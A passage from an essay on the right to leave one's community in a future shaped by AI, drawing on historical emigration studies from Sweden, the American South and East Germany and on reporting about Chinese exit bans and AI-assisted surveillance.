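Voluntary contracts might not solve this free-rider problem. If an agreement took effect only when every community joined, nobody could benefit without paying, but a single refusal, even from stubbornness, would cancel the plan. If it needed only 90 signatures, each community could hold out in the hope that 90 others would sign. People who can alter their own minds might even stop caring about animals on purpose so that nobody would ask them to pay. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore favour governments that can tax, though they want more research on voluntary methods.

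This is a problem for exit rights because a community that could escape the tax by withdrawing from the common government would get 59.5 instead of 50, and the others would have the same reason to withdraw. People can move freely among communities without harming the scheme only if they still owe the tax after they move, as they would under UniGov's tax on departing families. Kukathas's complaint that a payment that is easy for a rich town could ruin a monastery also applies to a common tax.

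Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge limits to the argument. People today often give a fixed share of their income to good causes, regardless of how much each dollar achieves, so they would not give more just because others had agreed to match them. Nationalists might prefer to fund something that benefits only their own nation. A shared goal may also be bad. If most communities wanted to punish wrongdoers very harshly, funding shared goals efficiently would produce more cruelty.

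### Liberalism Forever

The most familiar alternative to an archipelago is the kind of society many people already live in, with markets under democratic government. In their 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that these are the best institutions for the far future, including one with powerful AI and settlements in space.

Goldstein and Salib begin with Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial society, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, and concluded that capitalism would have to end. Instead, democracies built welfare states and broke up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib think that writers who worry about AI make a similar mistake by extending a dangerous trend into the future and leaving out how institutions would respond.

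Goldstein and Salib's case for liberal democracy does not require anyone to know what the best future is. Elections let people remove bad rulers without violence, and voters need only notice that things are going badly. Losers accept the result because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib expect elections to become more valuable as the range of possible futures widens, since people will make more mistakes and a long-lived dictator could preserve those mistakes for longer.

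Voting and exit share part of their justification, since both let people respond to a bad arrangement without first agreeing on a perfect one. But a vote can help someone who cannot move. An old farmer with poor prospects elsewhere has the same vote as a young nurse who could leave tomorrow, and a government that loses an election loses power over everyone at once.

Democracy also gives leaders a reason to provide public goods. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend and can either hand out money or build something worth 5 units to each of 1,000 residents. A ruler who needs ten supporters can give them 100 each and leave the other residents with nothing. A ruler who needs 501 supporters can give them only about 2 each, so building is better because it gives each of them 5. Goldstein and Salib take this idea from selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behavior by the number of supporters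 they need to stay in office.

However, the theory gives a leader no reason to help people who live under a different government. Goldstein and Salib picture a hierarchy of federations across space, in which wider federations have weaker common rules. The widest federation would be the natural one to collect a tax for something everyone valued, but in their picture it would have the least power to do so.

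Much of the information an economy depends on consists of preferences and skills that people cannot put into words but reveal when they choose what to buy and sell. Goldstein and Salib doubt that even a very capable AI planner could get this information without a market. They also argue that groups with linear values would still have something to trade. One civilisation might be better at building engines and another at building computers, so by specialising they could reach more galaxies and use them better than either could alone. This would increase their total resources, but Annie and Bob would still disagree about which god to honour with them.

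AI would force liberal institutions to change. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could create the most voters and win an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that just do what a particular person wants. For AIs with their own aims, a constitution could cap their total share of the vote or limit how fast they multiply. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that any one institution could become dominant enough to lock in its values, or that states funded by AI revenue would stop responding to their citizens.

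Goldstein and Salib are wary of proposals that aim more directly at a great future, such as MacAskill's "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill has defined it as a society with an expected value of at least half that of the best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib imagine that a small group with good morals could seize power and have a 20 percent chance of reaching that threshold, while liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45 percent of the best feasible value. The coup's expected value is only 10 percent, but it offers the only chance of viatopia.

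The example is a reasonable warning against aiming at a threshold, but it favors the coup by valuing failure at zero. If a failed attempt instead left a tyranny worth minus 50, the coup would be worth minus 30 on average. Goldstein and Salib note that MacAskill also wants to guard against AI-enabled coups and strengthen citizens against their governments, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

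Goldstein and Salib have a similar worry about a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend perhaps centuries working out its values before doing anything irreversible. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year is more than 360 times larger after 200 years. To keep the world stable enough for a long reflection, someone might have to forbid most of that growth.

The weakest part of *Liberalism Forever* is its reliance on people to notice what is wrong and on institutions to respond. Democracies have not stopped humans from killing about 200 million chickens a day, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, and chickens can neither vote nor leave. Liberal institutions also may not survive long enough to adapt. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports hearing no especially plausible account of how human interests would be respected after AGI, and suggests that the best plan is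 still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

### Preventing the worst and reaching the best

These writers disagree partly because they are answering different questions. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mainly asks how good the future could become. In his example, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, achieves 10 percent of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would add 2 percentage points of expected value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72, or 36 times as much.

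Exit rights matter mainly for how badly anyone may be treated. Suppose that in a society of 100 people, 99 have lives worth 90 and one has a life worth minus 200, so the average is 87.1. An exit right lets the worst-off person move to a life worth 50, but moving itself makes them worse off by 20, which leaves them at 30. Their life improves by 230, while the average rises only to 89.4. Someone who thinks a great future would have an average of 10,000 will consider this gain tiny, even though it is enormous for the person who left.

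MacAskill estimates that suffering and other bad things deserve perhaps four to ten times as much weight as good ones, and he calls for taking the risk of astronomical suffering seriously. But he suspects that work on improving good futures should usually take priority, partly because the risk of vast suffering is so hard to reduce. A guarantee of exit would be one fairly definite way to reduce it, at least for people who can leave.

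Goldstein and Salib want the institutions that produce the most value on average, and they set no minimum for each person. Rights and elections protect most people in their scheme, but a majority can still vote to neglect a small group. An exit right gives members of that group another protection. It also lets them do what the majority has forbidden, which matters if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a society might ban the most valuable things by mistake.

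Exit rights can also help with reaching the best future, mostly by keeping unusual ways of life available for others to try or copy. How much this helps depends on whether communities pay attention to one another. Goldstein and Salib argue that someone who wants to avoid unwelcome moral truths can retreat to the desert but may die there, while someone who preaches to strangers risks changing their own mind. Open debate should therefore favour better views over time, if truth helps a view spread more than catchiness does. In a rich archipelago, people could retreat in comfort. A community could shut out foreign ideas for centuries, as the founders of Christiantopia hoped to, and keep both its mistakes and its discoveries to itself.

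## Whether the threat of departure restrains rulers

Turgot believed that Europe's monarchies had to treat their subjects well if those subjects could leave. The same may be true even of a community that shuts out foreign ideas. His claim is hard to test because bad government also drives people away. Places that lose many people may therefore be badly governed even if the departures improve how they are governed.

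### Sweden and the voyage to America

About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the average population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz 2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019) examines whether the municipalities that lost the most people changed the most politically.

Karadja and Prawitz needed a cause of emigration that varied from place to place and was unrelated to local politics. Severe frosts ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867 and set off the first large wave of emigration. But frost also makes people poor, which could change their politics directly, so they controlled for it. They also controlled for each municipality's proximity to Gothenburg or Malmö, the ports that handled over 95 percent of emigrants. Their estimates rely only on the combination of the two, because a frost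 sent more people abroad from places near a port, where the journey was cheaper. Early emigrants then helped others to follow, and up to half of all emigrants travelled on prepaid tickets sent from America, so a frost in the 1860s could still affect how many people left decades later.

Doubling a municipality's emigration raised membership of trade unions and the Social Democratic Party by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality to the 90th percentile of membership. Ten percent more emigration raised the left's vote share by 1.2 points and turnout by 0.8 points. Participation in the general strike of 1909 was also higher where more people had emigrated.

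The best evidence on how rulers respond to emigration is what Swedish municipalities spent on welfare in 1918, when the richest residents could cast up to 40 votes each in local elections. Municipalities with more emigration were already spending more per person, before poorer residents had enough votes to demand it. In 1919, after the vote became equal, a doubling of emigration was associated with about 1.1 kronor more spending per person, or 40 percent of the average. Karadja and Prawitz think the wealthy were making concessions, although they cannot rule out other explanations.

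In a 2016 draft of the study, Karadja and Prawitz write that landowners feared a shortage of labourers and others in the elite feared a shortage of soldiers. In 1904 parliament debated a subsidy to help poor farmers buy land, and the minister of agriculture openly discussed whether to keep the plots so small that their owners would still have to work for someone else. A public commission on emigration published 21 volumes in 1913. It recommended political reforms to persuade people to stay and proposed no restrictions on leaving.

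The draft also describes Ljusne, a town where the main employer owned every building and banned union organising. After the local Social Democrats sent the king an incendiary telegram in 1906, the company fired their leaders, and the police threatened others with eviction. More than a hundred workers emigrated. One activist later said there had been "only two places for us in the world then, Ljusne or America". The affair badly damaged the owner's reputation, and when the plant closed a year later, the company announced pensions for its older workers.

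The statistical results are in dispute. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in a comment on *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, objects that the study ignores migration within Sweden and does not adequately control for other local differences. He argues that the results do not hold with better controls, a better measure of emigration, or a proper allowance for similarities between municipalities. The last point seems serious, because only 32 weather stations supplied the temperatures for about 2,400 municipalities, so many share the same frost readings. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom*, had answered an earlier version of the criticism. They argued that his controls remove most of the variation needed to detect an effect, and that their results hold under several alternatives.

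The commission's report shows, independently of these calculations, that some powerful Swedes reasoned as Turgot had predicted, but it does not show how much they gave up as a result.

### Planters who fined each other

Planters in the American South disliked having to compete for workers once slavery ended. Their states responded with "enticement" laws, which made it a crime to hire a worker who was under contract to someone else. An Arkansas law set the fine at $25 to $500. In Alabama in 1885, farm labourer Dan Ellington left his employer in March, although his contract ran until August. The state's supreme court upheld the conviction of the man who hired him next, who said he had not known about the contract. In 1911 a Black worker, John Bridges, quit after an argument over wages, and his former employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.

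These laws punished the person who offered a job, which worsened the worker's alternatives to staying. A right that protected only the worker's decision to leave would not have prohibited these laws.

Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, estimated the effect of these restrictions by comparing periods and states with different fines. One source was the work histories of 172 Black tenant farmers and labourers in Jefferson County, Arkansas. Doubling the average fine from $126 to $252 reduced a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year from 17 percent to 12 percent. Sharecroppers also became less likely to move up to a better kind of tenancy. The abstract of the published article gives a much larger effect, with a 10 percent higher fine reducing moves by 12 percent. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither is based on much variation, because the fine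 in Arkansas changed only twice during the period.

A 10 percent higher fine lowered farm wages by less than 0.2 percent. Naidu thinks this understates the harm, because the wage records cover day labourers while the laws mainly bound sharecroppers, who signed year-long contracts. Census data from 1940 suggest that the harm built up over time. Black farm workers who had spent their careers under higher fines gained less in pay as they got older, as one would expect if they had received fewer offers of better jobs.

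Each planter had to compete for workers, so planters as a group used the state to limit the competition. The pact among six neighbouring realms to return runaways would limit competition in much the same way. Black southerners still seem to have gained something from being able to move. The economic historian Robert Margo, whom Karadja and Prawitz cite, concluded that their mobility limited how far local governments could discriminate in school spending. But it did not win them the vote or end segregation.

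### East Germany before and after the Wall

East Germany lost about 250,000 people a year to West Germany in the first few years after its founding in 1949, according to internal figures reported in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025). Most were young and well educated, so the government worried about losing their labour. Their departure also embarrassed a state that claimed to be popular and to have a better system than West Germany's.

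The East German government had strong reasons to make people want to stay, but it chose to stop them from leaving instead. In 1952 it outlawed emigration and began to fortify the border with West Germany, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin, and departures kept rising. In August 1961 it built a wall around West Berlin. Emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 people a year, and for the next two decades the government gave permission mostly to people it saw as a burden, such as the retired, the sick and the disabled.

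In the earlier model's terms, the ruler responded to the threat of departure by raising the exit cost instead of improving treatment. Rulers often respond this way, though rarely so drastically. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* reports that 79 percent of present-day autocracies restrict their citizens' foreign travel in some way, compared with 4 percent of democracies.

The East German government still had to please its citizens after it built the Berlin Wall, because people who could not leave might rebel. It kept borrowing abroad to pay for consumer goods and generous welfare programmes.

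### Getting rid of opponents

A ruler who controls the border can decide who leaves. Hirschman and later writers, including the political scientist Emily Sellars in 2019, have described emigration as a safety valve that lets discontented people leave before they organise.

In 1980, after about 10,000 people hoping to emigrate crowded into the Peruvian embassy in Havana, Fidel Castro's government allowed boats from Florida to collect people from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 Cubans left within roughly six months. Officials called them scum and put some prisoners and psychiatric patients on the boats with them. The exodus let many people escape the government, but it gave the government little reason to treat the remaining Cubans better, since it had shown that it was content to see its critics go. The government survived for decades afterwards, though that does not prove that the departures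 helped it.

In East Germany, emigration worked as a safety valve. Anyone who wanted to leave had to apply for a visa, and applicants and their relatives could lose their jobs or university places. Officials normally refused a first application to see how determined the applicant was. People who persisted identified themselves as potential troublemakers, and the government could then send them away.

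In 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy. West Germany agreed to two loans of a billion marks each, on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union also pressed for concessions because it wanted a disarmament agreement. First-time visa applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Over two years, about 65,200 more people left than would have left at the earlier rate. East German officials saw a chance to remove "enemies, criminal elements, and other incorrigibles".

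At first the policy seemed to succeed, since crime fell in the counties that lost the most people. But attempts to cross the border illegally later rose in those counties. Across the country, they rose from about 5,000 a year before the 1984 wave to more than 13,200 afterwards. People who had left could help friends and relatives follow. Those who remained had also learned that defying the state was a good way to get a visa, so many applicants broke the law repeatedly. Officials complained in an internal report that each approved departure usually led to one or two new applications.

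Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, has a useful phrase for this, "voice in pursuit of exit", which he takes from the historian Rebecca Scott. She used it to describe enslaved people in Cuba who won their freedom by taking their owners to court for violating duties that an 1880 law imposed on owners.

The government chose whom to let go, so counties with many departures may have differed from the others in ways that also affected crime. Even so, the pattern suggests that letting people leave can relieve pressure for a year or two and add to it later.

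### When leaving fed protest

In 1989 the East German government lost control over who could leave. Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through it. Crowds in Leipzig began to demonstrate every Monday, and more than 300,000 people took part on 6 November. The Wall opened three days later, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist.

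Exit had weakened voice on the Nigerian railway, but Hirschman accepted in his 1993 essay that the two worked together in East Germany in 1989. Seeing so many people leave had moved others to demand a country worth staying in. Some demonstrators shouted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists in Leipzig told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean that they would stay despite disliking the place, or that the government would not get rid of them.

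In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff argues that the departures gave protesters a focal point. People hide their opinions under a dictatorship, so each discontented person may feel alone. When a neighbour leaves, they have evidence that others are discontented too. Pfaff, who had studied the question with Hyojoung Kim in 2003, thinks departures stop helping protest if too many people leave. If 20 people leave a town of 1,000, the other 980 learn that discontent is widespread. But if 400 leave, including the pastor and most of the people under 30, there may be nobody left to organise a march.

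Leaving can be a form of protest. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that it is often the only collective action available to ordinary people under an authoritarian government.

The same result may not occur elsewhere. East Germans could move to a much richer country that spoke their language and treated them as citizens, and few people elsewhere have such a good alternative. East Germany's rulers also had less room to compromise than those of Poland or Hungary, which would still be separate countries after democratic reform. Emigration can also weaken opposition. Karadja and Prawitz cite Anelli and Peri's finding that emigration from Italy during the financial crisis that began in 2008 held back political change there.

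The Swedish and East German cases suggest that it matters a good deal who chooses the emigrants. In Sweden, labourers decided for themselves whether to go, and landowners lost many they needed. East German officials picked people they wanted to lose, until Hungary let East Germans leave through its border.

### States funded by AI

All these rulers wanted people's labour. Planters needed sharecroppers, Swedish landowners needed farmhands, and East Germany built a wall largely to keep its skilled workers. If AI did almost all the work, a government might lose hardly any revenue when a million residents left, so their threat to leave would do little to restrain it.

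Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, they predict that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". They have in mind rentier states, such as some oil-rich Gulf monarchies, whose citizens do little to produce the state's income. They also expect AI systems to make more of the economy's decisions, so that markets respond less and less to what humans want.

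Goldstein and Salib reply that oil is the wrong comparison. The argument draws on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who said that a rentier state had to live on rents from abroad and that only a few people could be involved in earning them. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and sells it to foreigners. If citizens owned the AI, the government would have to collect taxes from them, and they could refuse to pay or shut down production. Norway also has large oil revenues, but its government depends on voters and private companies and still responds to its citizens.

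As for markets, Goldstein and Salib point out that a government could tax AI and give people the money. People would then still be the main customers, so companies would still have to make what people wanted.

The reply shows that the source of a state's income does not determine how it treats people. It is less reassuring about people who own no AI, because in Goldstein and Salib's account the government has to worry about the owners, who could stop the revenue. Goldstein and Salib accept that much depends on whether the government owns a single dominant AI, a few companies compete, ownership is widespread, or AIs own themselves. But they think voters would be safe even if one private company owned all the AI, since a majority could tax or seize it. That protection comes from voting rather than exit, and it assumes that elections still decide who governs.

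Redistribution could also make it harder to leave. Suppose a resident has no job and receives 40 a year from a public fund that owns AI companies. If the payment stops when she emigrates, leaving costs her an extra 40 a year, which could make her threat to leave useless. She is then in much the same position as a Hutterite who leaves the colony with nothing. If the payment follows her abroad, she depends less on her government, and the fund could strengthen her threat to leave.

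Rulers have also needed people as soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Goldstein and Salib discuss the theory that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution, by giving the poor a promise of redistribution that would be hard to revoke. Machines that could put down any revolt would remove that motive. Goldstein and Salib answer that new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to the state, and that the AIs enforcing the state's orders might have aims of their own. Either is possible, but a population that has to rely on one or the other is in a weak position.

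### When a ruler has reason to treat people well

A simple calculation helps explain why the threat of departure has had such different effects. Suppose that treating a resident decently costs the ruler 30 and treating them harshly costs nothing, but residents treated harshly will leave unless the ruler guards the border. The table shows the ruler's gain from each resident under three policies.

| Value of a resident and cost of guarding them | Decent treatment | Harsh treatment, guarded border | Harsh treatment, open border |
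|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 100, guarding costs 40 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Worth 100, guarding costs 20 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| Worth 5, guarding costs 20 | −25 | −15 | 0 |

In the first row, the ruler does best by treating people decently, as Turgot hoped. Sweden came closest to this, although its parliament also considered restrictions. The second row resembles East Germany, where people were valuable but a wall seemed easier than reform. The third row describes a ruler who has AI and little use for the population.

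An enforced exit right would rule out the middle policy. In the second row, the ruler's best remaining choice is then to treat people decently. A right to leave therefore restrains rulers most when they need their people and could otherwise hold them by force. In the third row, the ruler would have opened the border anyway and loses nothing by granting the right. People who can use it may escape, but it does not help those who stay.

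This third ruler might be less likely to build a wall, but rulers also have reasons other than labour to hold people. East Germany's leaders also disliked what mass departure implied about socialism, and a ruler might want worshippers, hostages or simply someone to rule. A resident may be worth far more to a ruler as proof that the ruler's religion is true than as a worker.

The same arithmetic applies to the places people might flee to. When the United States took in Swedish labourers, it had farms and factories where they could work. If AI did that work, a newcomer might contribute 5 and cost 30 to house and support, so a government that cared only about its own gain would turn her away. Rulers might then be more willing to let people leave, while other countries became less willing to admit them.

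## Whether AI makes leaving easier to block or to protect

A government that no longer needed most people's labour might still badly want to stop the people who build its AI from leaving. China's government already limits such people's travel. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In April 2026 it told Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI startup that had moved from China to Singapore, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). By May, important AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

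In September the controls were extended to some families. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. It adds that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. A young engineer who expects to lose her passport once she becomes important has a good reason to leave before then.

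The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers handing their passports to their employers. AI is the motive for these controls, but holding passports requires no advanced technology.

### Six steps, any of which can fail

To leave, a person has to learn that somewhere better exists, come to want to go there, make a plan, cross the border, gain admission and stay safe afterwards. Suppose she has an 80 percent chance of managing each step, independently of the others. Her chance of managing all six is about 26 percent. A helper who makes one step certain raises that to 33 percent, but a ruler who cuts her chance at one step to 5 percent lowers it to less than 2 percent. Rulers can therefore concentrate on whichever step is easiest to block, while protectors have to attend to all six.

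AI could be useful to both sides at every step.

| Step | What AI could do for a ruler | What AI could do for a leaver or protector |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of alternatives | Filter messages and news from outside | Translate foreign sources and answer questions |
| Forming the wish | Argue for staying in millions of private conversations | Let people talk through doubts they dare not share |
| Planning | Spot likely leavers from bookings and messages | Explain routes, costs and visa rules |
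| Crossing the border | Watch cameras and sensors day and night | Find new fences and guard posts in satellite images |
| Gaining admission | Produce false accusations against emigrants | Help prepare applications and evidence |
| Staying safe afterwards | Track and harass emigrants cheaply | Detect fake accounts and coordinated threats |

Most of the table describes what is possible. The documented cases are more lopsided, and at several steps AI has hardly figured in them.

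### Learning about life elsewhere

North Korea restricts what people can learn mainly by controlling their movements and listening to their calls. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea* (2024), which draws on interviews with almost 150 North Koreans outside the country, describes a former secret police officer who used to speak with relatives back home twice a year. Between January 2020 and December 2022, he spoke with them once. His relatives needed a broker with a Chinese phone, but travel restrictions kept them away from the border area where such brokers work.

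Human Rights Watch does not attribute any of this to AI, but AI could remove one limit on the listening, the number of people it takes. If people in a country make a million five-minute calls a day, a government needs more than 10,000 listeners working eight-hour shifts to hear them all. With software that transcribes calls and picks out talk of leaving, it needs very few. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (2026), an essay on worlds made of many separate cultures, Max Ramsahoye imagines the extreme case, in which "AI-policed digital borders" screen all incoming information.

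AI translation can also make leaving easier. In July, China's State Council (2026), the country's cabinet, issued a regulation on leaving and entering the country. The newsletter Sinocism published an English version that the AI model Claude had translated and a person had edited. A Uyghur speaker could use the same kind of tool to read Norway's asylum rules without asking a local interpreter, who might inform on her.

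She would need a device that her government does not control and, unless the model runs on the device, a connection that nobody monitors. A model stored on her phone could tell her a great deal about the outside world without the internet, but the phone would then be evidence against her. According to a leaked Chinese bulletin from 2017, described in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, removing "harmful software" helped curb communication within Xinjiang and with people abroad. Xinjiang is the region in north-western China where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live.

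### Whether AI can talk people out of leaving

A ruler might find it easier to persuade people to stay than to stop them from leaving. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest recent test of AI persuasion. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, the researchers used 19 AI models to try to change people's minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that received no AI persuasion.

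The most persuasive set-up moved answers by about 16 points on average, and more than a third of that effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

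These are large effects for a short conversation. But people risk nothing by changing a survey answer about a policy, whereas a wish to leave home often grows out of years of experience. A woman whose husband beats her has evidence about her marriage that no chatbot can argue away. On the other hand, the participants could read and hear whatever they liked after the conversation, which people in a closed society cannot. Nobody has tested what happens when an adult spends ten years with an assistant that always favours the ruler and hears very little else. The experiment may therefore understate or overstate how far AI could shape such a person's wishes.

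It does suggest where the danger is greatest. Ramsahoye worries about propaganda that exploits each person's psychological weaknesses, but personal tailoring did little in the experiment, and information did a lot. A ruler would then gain more from controlling which facts people can find than from knowing their personalities. An honest adviser from outside could also be persuasive, provided people could reach one. (A ruler who could design minds that never wanted to leave would not need to persuade anyone.)

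### Planning without being noticed

The clearest case of software helping to pick out people for detention is in Xinjiang, where police used the Integrated Joint Operation Platform to combine data about residents and flag some as suspicious. This is a form of predictive policing, in which police use software to select people for attention before anyone has shown that they committed a crime.

In one week of June 2017, the IJOP platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures of Xinjiang, according to *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), a document leaked to journalists. The authorities criminally detained 706 of them and sent 15,683 to what they called education and training, together about two-thirds of those flagged. The Irish Times notes that they put another 2,096 under preventative surveillance. The platform helped officials choose whom to investigate, and people then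 carried out the detentions. The bulletin does not show that those flagged wanted to emigrate, and the 2017 system was much cruder than current AI.

Predicting who will try to leave is attractive to a ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of a million residents are planning to escape, and software correctly flags 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 planners and 9,990 other people. This would be nearly useless to police who had to prove each case in court, but a ruler who can detain all 10,890 people catches most of the planners and frightens anyone else who was thinking about leaving.

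Some evidence also suggests that officials want better tools. OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would have compared transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people on a watch list. OpenAI banned the account. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build the tool (Washington Times, 2025), so the case is evidence of an intention. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said in a CNN interview carried by KRDO that the Chinese Communist Party had been watching its population long before AI, and that officials now hoped to use AI to "get a little bit better".

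AI advice could help people plan to leave without going to an agent or a relative. For example, a chatbot can explain a visa form to someone who has told nobody that she wants to go. This matters more now in China, because the new regulation requires anyone who sells advice on leaving or helps with the documents to register with the authorities.

However, the chatbot's provider may know. OpenAI could catch the official because it could see what he typed, and a provider under a ruler's orders could catch a would-be emigrant the same way. The regulation also lets Chinese officials ask travellers for electronic data when they check their identity and reasons for travel, so officials at the airport might learn of her plans from a saved conversation even if the provider kept it private.

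### Fences, guards and exit bans

North Korea shows how completely a government can close a border without advanced AI. From about 2001 until the pandemic began in 2020, between 1,000 and 2,000 North Koreans reached South Korea in a typical year, according to *The Development of North Korea's Northern Border Wall* (2024). Most others who escaped stayed in hiding in China. After the pandemic began, the government built new fences and ordered guards to shoot anyone who approached the border without permission.

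Human Rights Watch examined satellite images of 321 kilometres of North Korea's border with China. It found almost 500 kilometres of new fences, since much of the border now has two layers, and 6,820 guard posts and other security facilities, or one every 110 metres and 20 times as many as in 2019. Fahy (2025), in *A New Low for North Korean Human Rights*, adds that landmines killed several people who tried to escape in 2023, and that arrivals in South Korea fell to 63, the fewest since the famine of the 1990s. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea* (2025) records that the restrictions on movement were still in force in 2024.

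A former factory worker told Human Rights Watch that the pressure on everyone to watch each other frightened her more than the fences did. Corrupt guards used to help people cross. Traders bribed soldiers not to intervene, until a crackdown made the soldiers too frightened to accept.

At the border, AI could help a ruler most by reducing the need for guards, who might take bribes to support their families. A camera can recognise a human figure and alert a distant command post. Whoever runs the system could still be corrupt, but one honest supervisor could watch a stretch of border that used to need fifty honest guards.

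China relies more on documents. It uses exit bans, which are orders that stop a particular person from leaving. Hong Kong Free Press' *China steps up use of exit bans under Xi Jinping* (2023) reports that the campaign group Safeguard Defenders counted 15 laws allowing these bans by 2023, five of them new or amended since 2018. The number of cases mentioning exit bans in the Supreme Court's database rose eightfold between 2016 and 2020. Safeguard Defenders estimates that at least tens of thousands of people are under a ban at any one time, and that bans based on ethnicity affect millions more. Many people learn that they can't leave only when they get to the airport.

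The State Council's regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, widens these powers. Officials can ban people from leaving for between six months and three years after certain offences. For breaches of technology export rules that might endanger China's industrial or technological security, the relevant article sets no time limit. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they may tell the person nothing if disclosure could affect national security or a criminal investigation. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has tried to reassure ordinary travellers by saying the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities.

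Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the bans will stay so narrow. In June 2026 officials stopped the human rights lawyer Yu Wensheng, his wife and their son from leaving, saying they threatened national security. The wife of the detained artist Gao Zhen also cannot leave, which has kept the couple's seven-year-old son, a foreign citizen, in Beijing.

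A database that any airport can check makes exit bans easy to enforce, but databases are much older than modern AI. AI might add a way to choose whom to ban, by going through far more messages, payments and contacts than officials could read.

North Korea cannot hide a 300-kilometre fence from satellites it doesn't control, and AI could use their images to count guard posts every week. But satellite images can't show whether a person's name is in a Chinese database or whether an employer is holding a worker's passport. Even when monitors find a new fence, it stays up unless someone has the power and will to make the government remove it.

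### After the border

AI can help a refugee fill in forms, translate evidence and find out which countries might accept her, but it can't force a country to take her in. China sends North Koreans back when it finds them, so a well-written application is of little use to someone hiding there.

Governments can also pursue people in the countries that admit them, a practice researchers call transnational repression. ICIJ's *China Targets* (2025), an investigation by a network of journalists, found that China had misused Interpol, the international police organisation, to pursue its targets and had sent informers into activist groups abroad. Pressure on relatives at home is often the most effective method. Safeguard Defenders describes officials barring people from leaving China to force someone overseas to return.

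Human Rights Watch's *China* (2025) describes how the Chinese authorities control Uyghurs' travel abroad. Since 2016 the authorities in Xinjiang have confiscated many passports. They now let some Uyghurs make short trips, but often allow only one member of a family to travel at a time. They may also require an official to act as guarantor. If the traveller doesn't come back, the guarantor and the family could suffer for it. An official checks in with the traveller regularly while she is abroad. When she returns, officials take her passport again and question her about the people she met.

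Officials can also put pressure on emigrants who hope to visit home. One Uyghur language school abroad, which opened in 2014, had closed by January 2025 because parents had learned that they could be denied a visa to visit Xinjiang if they sent a child there. Officials were using software in this kind of vetting as early as 2017. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, under a heading about "backflow prevention".

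More recent AI has made harassment easier. In February 2026 OpenAI described an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to CyberScoop, the reports revealed a worldwide effort to harass and silence critics of China. ChatGPT refused to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, but weeks later the user's prompts suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

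OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who asked its models for insulting comments about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. The models refused to write personal attacks on him. The same people had posed online as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. With an AI model, one official can write for hundreds of such characters. But threatening a dissident's mother doesn't require well-written text, and AI that detects fake accounts doesn't protect her.

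### Asking people whether they want to stay

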